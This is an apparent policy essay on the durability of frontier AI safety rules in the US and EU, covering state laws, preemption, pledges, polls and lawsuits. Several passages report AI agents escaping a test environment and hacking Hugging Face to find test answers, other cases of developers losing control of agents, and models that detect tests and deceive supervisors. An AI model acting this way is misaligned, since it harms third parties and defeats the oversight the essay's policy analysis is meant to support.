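Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. The order did not let the government stop a release. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter but had not finished it when President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

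Some of Biden's policy survived. The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute it had set up around the time of the order, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Three states also used the order's figure of 10^26 in their own laws.

### California's veto and its second attempt

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill caused more discussion and controversy than any other state AI bill had, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from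 a cyberattack.

Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in the state's debate (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

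Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a new bill that drew on their report. A California Assembly committee analysis calls it "much narrower than its predecessor". *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it further.

The law's full duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it secures its weights. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing,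 it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The law does not let the government block a release, and each company decides how much risk is acceptable. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this as a way to gather evidence. Companies know the most about their models, so they design the safeguards and disclose the results, which the government can check and use to write better rules later. This approach makes sense when nobody knows which safeguards work, but it depends on the government getting the right information.

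### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after lawmakers agreed to replace much of it with provisions close to California's. Unlike California, New York added an office to oversee developers. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) consider the similarity between the two laws more important than the remaining differences.

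Illinois followed in July 2026 and was the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Safety frameworks required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
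| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid them to take notes or copies. They check whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, but don't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough. The large developers also share the cost of running the programme, which should protect it from budget cuts, as fees have partly protected drug review.

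This approach has support beyond the safety movement. The American Enterprise Institute gave a platform to airline deregulation in the 1970s, and its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

### The European law

The EU's AI Act is older and stricter than the state laws. Since August 2025 it has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Google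 and Anthropic signed and Meta refused to sign. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can order a company to withdraw a model, and it can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

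In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 or August 2028, but it left the timing of the duties for general-purpose models unchanged. *Empires of Exceptionalism*, a paper from the Brussels research institute ECIPE, suggests why the EU legislated when California's governor would not. Without an EU-wide law, member states might have passed conflicting laws and divided the EU's market, whereas California saw no immediate harm in waiting.

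### Promises that companies rewrote

In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they set themselves.

The companies could change these policies whenever they liked. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that let it relax some safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if its competitors continued. This reasonable argument applied equally in 2023, when the company made the promise. Competition had become fiercer since then, and keeping the promise would have put the company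 at a greater disadvantage.

California's SB 53 was already in force by then, but it did not prevent the change. It requires a large developer to follow its published framework but lets the developer rewrite that framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore holds a developer to a commitment only until the developer withdraws it, whereas a drug company can't lower the standard of proof for its own medicine.

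### Washington against the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rules for AI developers to replace them. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Supporters of preemption make a serious argument that one state's rules can affect everyone, because a model reaches users in every state. In testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee, Frazier warned that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could deprive all Americans of better tools. Noll had raised a similar concern about state regulation in the 1990s. But the three frontier laws share most of their definitions, so a company can comply with all three using much the same documents. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the states coordinated them intentionally,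 and expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. The concern is stronger for the many other state AI laws, of which legislatures passed almost 150 in 2025.

Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order. A president cannot cancel a state law this way, so the order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to look for federal grants they could withhold. Dunne credits the order with leading Colorado, Utah and Texas to repeal or narrow some of their AI rules, which probably overstates its effect, since Colorado had already postponed its main AI law in August. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within days of the order, and Illinois passed its law the following year. In June 2026 Trump issued another order, this one on voluntary testing of AI models.

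Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The main proposals on frontier models combined some federal duties with limits on the states.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have put existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The Commerce Department's AI centre would have licensed private organisations to audit the largest developers twice a year.

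In return, the draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The suspension would have covered the three frontier laws but left many rules on how people use AI in force. The sunset on the preemption would have given Congress a reason to return to the subject. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labour unions and consumer groups also objected. A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

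In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. In their summary, the sponsors say that uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork of state regulations, which implies that federal rules would displace at least some state ones. A revised version followed in November.

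Anthropic had also been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. The bill would have let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not have required auditors to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Two other, less developed proposals were a Senate draft based on a duty of care, a general legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and an outline for a SAFE AI Act.

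Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That week Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer, both Democrats, led a bipartisan appeal for a vote (Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). By early December Congress had not enacted any of the frontier proposals. Any bill not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

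California and Illinois have prepared for a federal law. California may let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own, provided the federal rules are about as strict or stricter. Illinois will accept federal rules in place of its law only if they also require equivalent audits. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have ended the state's rules as soon as federal rules overlapped with them, however weak the federal rules were. Conditions like those in the California and Illinois laws help if Congress sets a minimum standard and leaves stricter state laws alone, but they offer no protection if Congress decides to override the states.

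### A threshold that progress overtakes

Rules can also become less effective without repeal or preemption. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but what developers can do with that much computation keeps changing.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. Suppose a developer trained a model with just over SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations in January 2026, when the law took effect. At that rate, matching it in January 2028 would take an eighth of the computation, or about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and the law would not cover the equally capable new model. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would still cover it, but not a model trained to the same level three months later. The estimate is uncertain and comes from data up to 2023, so the true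 rate may now be quite different.

Larger training budgets have the opposite effect, since they push more models over the threshold. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the American threshold. The largest training runs were growing four- or fivefold a year, so the leading companies needed only about a year to reach it. This is less of a problem for small firms, because SB 53 gives developers with $500 million or less in revenue much lighter duties.

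Computing thresholds will continue to cover the leading developers as long as they train larger and larger models. The thresholds are more likely to miss the companies behind them, which could reach the same dangerous capabilities later and more cheaply. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes this criticism, and California's legislature accepted part of it. The findings in SB 53 state that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed".

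SB 53 counts the computation used to improve a model after its first training run, which closes one loophole. It also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. But the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to make them. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, which makes the EU's rule easier to update but also easier to weaken.

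### Incidents that the law does not count

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" has four parts:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain causes
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
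- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke such behaviour

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho reports that state officials said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. The first three parts of the threshold require a developer to report only after somebody has been hurt or the damage is enormous. The fourth part covers some warning signs, but only when the model deceives its own developer.

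SB 1047 would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. Its definition included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this clearly raised the risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, said after the attack that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

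The definition was narrow from the start, so this isn't strictly erosion, but the law can stay in force for years and still miss the evidence it was meant to collect. A definition like California's would also have excluded the stuck valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the missed warning before Three Mile Island, because it hurt nobody. Illinois copied all four parts of the definition almost word for word, so its shorter reporting deadline won't help with incidents outside them. According to Ziosi, California still has to get enough information about serious incidents to the government, among other things.

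### Whether the legal form predicted survival

The record looks orderly if one sorts it by legal form.

| Form | Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Reports on safety tests, 2023 | Revoked after fifteen months |
| Statute | EU duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 |
| Statute | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| Statute | New York's RAISE Act | Begins in January 2027 |
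| Statute | Illinois's audit law | Begins in stages, 2027–28 |
| Voluntary pledge | Anthropic's promise to pause | Dropped after 29 months |

Every statute has survived, but the president's order and the best-known pledge have not. This fits Lewis's finding that agencies created by statute tend to last longer than those created by executive action.

However, the statutes are so new that their survival so far is almost no evidence of how durable they are. By 5 December 2026 SB 53 had existed for just over fourteen months, about two weeks less than Biden's order lasted. Anthropic's pledge outlived the order by more than a year and is still the longest-lived of the American rules in the table. The combined age of the three state laws was about two and a half years. Even if they faced the peak risk that Ragusa found for major federal laws, about 13 percent every two years, there would be about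 an 84 percent chance that all three had survived intact.

The table also leaves out SB 1047, which never became law, and the first version of the RAISE Act. Both would have stopped companies from releasing some models. Governors removed those restrictions before either bill took effect, leaving mostly a duty to publish. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a law firm's summary written before Newsom signed SB 53, reported that analysts expected the bill to survive his review because it relied on disclosure instead of engineering requirements. American statutes may therefore look more durable partly because only undemanding ones became law. The EU's law is a partial exception because the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but it has had that power only since August.

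The state laws will face harder tests in 2027 and 2028. California will have a new governor in January 2027 because Newsom cannot serve a third term. Companies' duties under New York's law begin the same month, and Illinois will require companies to start paying for audits in January 2028.

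## Coalitions, evidence and crises that could decide the future of AI rules

The state laws on frontier AI will face their next tests under a new Congress, since Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. About two-thirds of Americans say they want more regulation of AI, but a few companies that bear most of the cost can still defeat rules with such broad support.

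### Who wants binding rules

Few groups outside the industry care mainly about disasters caused by the most capable models. The table shows roughly where the main groups stand, though each has members who disagree.

| Group | Usual position | Main interest |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Divided | One national standard that also binds rivals |
| Developers that publish their models' weights | Against limits on release | They cannot recall a model once others have copied it |
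| Venture investors | Mostly against | Low costs for the start-ups they own |
| Unions | For | Jobs, and limits on how employers use AI |
| Child-safety groups | For | Chatbots and companion apps |
| Religious groups | Mostly for | Families, work and human dignity |
| State attorneys general | Against preemption | Keeping their power to sue |
| Security officials | Divided | Early warning of dangerous abilities, and a lead over China |

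These groups can unite quickly against a common threat. In 2025, unions, child-safety groups and 40 state attorneys general from both parties opposed the proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht, an AI policy researcher, explains that the ban threatened the rules each group cared about most. He expects uniting them behind a particular law on frontier AI to be much harder, because a union that worries about jobs can ask for a law about jobs instead. Advocates might add a clause on frontier AI to a popular child-safety bill, but the bill's main supporters would have little reason to defend the clause if the industry objected.

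Leicht therefore urged safety advocates to make a deal before the midterms. They would accept preemption of a fairly broad set of state laws in return for a narrow but strong federal law that included at least light testing before release. He thought their bargaining position would only get worse. The election has made that prediction look doubtful, but he was right that jobs and other everyday concerns would dominate the politics of AI.

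Developers disagree with each other and sometimes with their own executives. OpenAI asked California to strengthen its safety law in August 2026, while its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a campaign against state rules. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on leading firms to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also wanted to let safety measures catch up. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) contrasts them with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who played down the danger. Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. A developer that already spends heavily on safety has more reason to want a law that makes its rivals do the same.

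### Campaign money and the midterms

AI companies and their investors also fought over regulation through super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. These groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, and its largest donors include Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which gave $20 million to an affiliated group, Public First Action, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy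 the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic did not allow its money to be spent on elections, but Amodei gave Public First $1 million himself.

Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million, more than a quarter of the $79 million, for and against Alex Bores in a Democratic congressional primary in New York City. Bores is a co-author of the state's RAISE Act. Leading the Future defeated him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and did not oppose the act.

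After that the networks mostly avoided close races. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

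These results are weak evidence of how many votes the money changed. Candidates in safe seats would have won anyway, and most Republicans whom either network backed lost in a terrible year for their party. But Leicht had expected Leading the Future to scare members of Congress away from safety groups just by threatening to spend, and that threat is probably weaker now. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

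In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) argues that the election made a strong federal law much more likely, although AI decided few votes. On his early count, Democrats could hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that usually end debate on a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would have to win over 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. A frontier AI law would therefore almost certainly need President Donald Trump's signature.

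Hashim expects Congress to pass a stricter bill than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, and thinks Trump might sign it. That seems optimistic, since Trump promised in September never to "stifle" AI. Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed limits on AI and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. But a law that passed with only a handful of Republican votes would be an obvious target when Republicans next controlled the government.

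### What the polls asked

Three national polls from the autumn of 2026 found large majorities for tighter control of AI: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AP-NORC survey that Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

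| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | What American AI companies should do about powerful systems | 30% stop until someone can evaluate their safety, 47% slow down |
| Labow | The speed of AI development in the United States | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
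| Navigator Research | The amount of regulation | 66% want more, 12% want less |

Most Republicans agreed with the majority, with 54 percent saying AI is moving too fast and 61 percent wanting more regulation. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 percent of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. That leaves room for a bipartisan law, but it also means neither party has built its reputation on passing one.

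People can support AI safety rules in a poll without giving anything up. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht pointed out that safety rules polled well but did not appear when people listed the issues they cared about most. That had begun to change by October 2026, when Navigator Research found that more people wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority, though they still put inflation and the economy first.

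Pollsters also get different answers about China depending on how they ask. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But 69 percent told Quinnipiac that staying ahead of China mattered. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that it is unclear how people would rank that goal against safety. Opponents of a frontier law would try to make voters choose between safety and staying ahead of China.

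### Who would lose from repeal

Older rules often lasted because some organised group came to depend on them. Frontier AI rules have created almost no such groups so far. Illinois will require audits, which should give auditing firms a reason to defend its law. But the law covers only the largest developers, probably no more than a dozen companies, so AI auditing will be a small industry unless other states or Congress copy the requirement.

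Insurers could become stronger allies. In 2025 several asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies, because they could not estimate the possible losses. Audits and incident reports would help them set prices. Insurers could then require an audit as a condition of cover, and that requirement might survive even if the state law did not. But insurers can also protect themselves by refusing to cover AI at all, and those that do have little interest in the rules.

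Developers that have already paid to comply may also prefer to keep the rules, as some manufacturers did with pollution controls. But auditors and large developers would benefit from an expensive audit whether or not it made anyone safer, and they might resist replacing it with something better.

### The case against binding rules

Opponents say that frontier rules protect large companies from competition. If complying with a law cost every developer $10 million a year, that would be 2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.02 percent for one that earns $50 billion. The state laws reduce this problem by giving smaller developers lighter duties. Pre-market approval would be harder to adjust for small companies, because they could not sell a model while they waited for a decision.

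Delay would also hurt people who never find out about it, as slow drug approval does. For instance, a more capable model might have helped researchers find a treatment a year earlier. Security teams also want the best models so they can find and fix flaws in their software before attackers exploit them.

Opponents of American AI rules argue that they slow American companies while Chinese companies keep going. Trump says that the race will have one winner and no "second place". The argument is a serious objection to long reviews or a pause that only one country observes. It hardly applies to publishing a safety framework, which does not delay anything. Rules that make developers protect their model weights might even help the United States keep its lead, because they make models harder to steal.

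Leicht's *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) adds a political objection to rules against future dangers. Such rules impose paperwork at once, while their benefits come later, if ever. Advocates have to describe frightening possibilities to get the rules passed, and they lose credibility when the harm does not come as soon as expected. Leicht thought this had already happened with warnings about AI and biological weapons. He suggested waiting until the risks were more tangible and building government expertise in the meantime. The hacking incidents of 2026 have made one of those risks tangible, which weakens his case for waiting.

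The case against AI rules is strongest for licensing and approval requirements and fairly weak for the disclosure laws now in force. But disclosure laws also do less to prevent harm, so the rules that are easiest to defend politically may protect people least.

### Who produces the evidence

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and they decide how much outsiders can see. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute both test frontier models, mostly through voluntary agreements with the companies. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, also relies on developers for access. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it received confidential information about the model, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. An evaluator in this position can do honest work,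 but it may hesitate to offend a company that could refuse it access next time.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an early test of how much voluntary disclosure leaves out. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests. The company had publicly disclosed 27. The two counts may cover different kinds of event, and no court has yet examined the claim.

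The attorney general's subpoena to OpenAI may have revealed more than the reporting duties in SB 53, which according to state officials did not cover even the July break-in. Outsiders cannot be sure, because companies send the state their regular summaries of internal risks in confidence.

There is also little evidence on the cost of complying. The extra cost is probably small for the largest developers, since several of them published safety frameworks before any law required it. The cost of independent audits will become clearer once Illinois requires them.

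### Looking for an AI equivalent of the cheap air fare

Critics of airline regulation could point to the low fares on flights within California, a comparison any traveller could understand. There is no comparison as clear for AI rules yet. A developer normally sells the same model in every state, so people in Texas get whatever protection California's law provides, and researchers have no unregulated group for comparison.

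Europe may offer a better comparison, and opponents of regulation could be the first to use it. If useful models regularly reached Americans months before Europeans, these opponents could point to an "AI lag" like the drug lag of the 1960s. In 2024 Meta withheld certain models from the EU, and Apple postponed AI features on its phones there. But Meta was worried mainly about data protection and Apple about competition law, so those cases are little evidence of how frontier safety rules affect releases.

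Supporters of the rules need a measurement more like the blood tests that showed the harm from leaded petrol. An independent laboratory could give every new model the same tests and publish how often its agents exceeded their limits or deceived their supervisors. If the rate fell at companies that faced strict audits and stayed high elsewhere, that would be evidence that the rules work. However, models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from ordinary use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. Developers that are already careful may also be more likely to choose strict audits, which would make the audits look more effective than they are.

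### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face. According to California's complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to their test. The agents gained access to five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no damage to its other public models and services.

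OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and published a longer report in August. The company said it was isolating its tests more thoroughly, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring. In September, several heads of AI companies called for more caution, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

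The next day Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord was voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and have a board committee review the results. They were already doing some of this or had promised to before (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

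The accord says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". It could make a law easier to pass by getting companies used to outside auditors, but it could also give Congress a reason to wait. American reactor owners inspected each other fairly effectively after Three Mile Island, but they were backed by a regulator that could close a plant, and nobody has that power over an American AI developer.

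California took the strongest action. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security. The suit asks for civil penalties, any profits from the alleged violations and court orders to change how OpenAI works. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem every major laboratory has found, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. If that is true, it may help OpenAI in court, but it also strengthens the argument for industry-wide rules.

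Bonta also argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. If a court agrees, voluntary promises would carry more legal weight than they seemed to, because a state could punish a company for breaking them without an AI-specific law. Companies might respond by promising less. They might also disclose fewer incidents, since California relies partly on problems that OpenAI reported itself. American aviation has partly solved the disclosure problem. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator usually does not penalise them for unintentional violations they report promptly.

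### Whether near misses build support

The Hugging Face break-in led to an accord and a lawsuit but no federal law. The poisonings of 1937 pushed a stalled drug bill through Congress within a year, but nobody died in the break-in, and most people had probably never used Hugging Face.

Polls so far suggest that the incidents have not transformed public opinion or worn out public concern. The share of Americans who want more regulation rose by six percentage points between December 2025 and October 2026, according to Navigator Research. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was about the same in September as in March. Opposition to a local data centre rose from 65 to 72 percent over those six months. Each poll had a margin of error of around 3.5 points, which makes the margin on the difference about 5 points, so the rise is probably real.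 Electricity bills may explain this rise better than the incidents involving rogue agents.

Attention could still fade. OpenAI alone has admitted to dozens of incidents, and reporters will not treat each new one as front-page news. People may also wrongly conclude from a long series of harmless escapes that the danger is under control, as the nuclear industry did before Three Mile Island.

Waiting for a clear disaster is also a poor strategy because the first serious accident might be a catastrophe. Leicht warns that AI "could go well up until it goes really badly". A disaster could also lead Congress to pass a hasty law aimed at preventing a repeat of that accident rather than the next one. Near misses are more useful if someone investigates them and turns the findings into a bill that is ready when attention returns.

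### Proposals to make the rules last

*AI policy must fail gracefully*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, argues that a safety regime should keep working when the officials in charge are hostile or incompetent, just as an aeroplane should be able to land after losing an engine. It therefore recommends putting rules in statutes instead of executive orders and giving several institutions the power to enforce them.

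Having several enforcers helps when one of them fails to act. When the leaders of the consumer finance bureau stopped most of its work in 2025, state attorneys general could still sue under much of the same federal law. Similarly, California sued OpenAI while the federal government was relying on a voluntary accord. Most states lack the technical staff for such cases, so the essay proposes a federally funded team of experts at the Federal Trade Commission to help them. It concedes that this would probably need a Democratic president and a Democratic majority in at least one house of Congress.

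Whistleblowers also need a way around an uncooperative agency. Many existing protections apply only to people who report a violation of the law, and few federal laws cover frontier AI, so an engineer who sees a model do something dangerous in a test may have no protected way to report it. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which has supporters in both parties, would cover workers who reasonably believe they have found a serious AI danger, even if nobody has broken a law. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A hostile department could still hastily reject the complaint before the deadline, but it would have to put its reasons on the record.

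The essay also proposes giving Congress its own technical experts again. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study scientific questions for members of both parties. By 1995 it had about 140 permanent staff and cost roughly $22 million a year. The new Republican majority, which considered it slow and unnecessary, ended its funding that year, and it closed. Senators from both parties have since proposed reviving it, and in 2019 Congress's auditor, the GAO, set up a team that does some similar work.

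The office's closure also shows a weakness in the proposal to rely on statutes. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, but the office has no staff or budget. A statute protects an institution better from a president than from Congress. Fees from developers could protect an AI regulator's budget, but they would create the same risk of capture as in drug approval.

In an earlier essay, Leicht suggests starting with institutions because they meet less resistance than binding rules. The American record gives this some support, since the government's AI testing centre outlived President Joe Biden's executive order. But the centre that survived was friendlier to industry and had no power to demand access, so an institution can outlast the policy it was meant to serve.

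Scheduled reviews would let legislators correct rules that stop making sense. They work best when both sides would lose if the law lapsed, as with the fees that pay for drug reviews. If a frontier AI law expired after five years, developers that disliked it would only have to block its renewal to end it. A safer design would require a public review every year or two and leave the law in force unless the legislature voted to change it.

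The main objection to all these proposals is that they could protect bad rules as well as good ones. Congress kept its controls on trucking for 45 years, long after economists had shown how wasteful they were. AI changes much faster than trucking did, so a test that detects danger in 2027 may be useless by 2030. Asterisk accepts that dividing authority would also slow down a future administration with good ideas. Legislators could reduce the risk of locking in bad rules by fixing the duties to report and allow inspections in statute, while letting a regulator update the thresholds and tests, as the European Commission can. However, this also makes the thresholds and tests easier to weaken.
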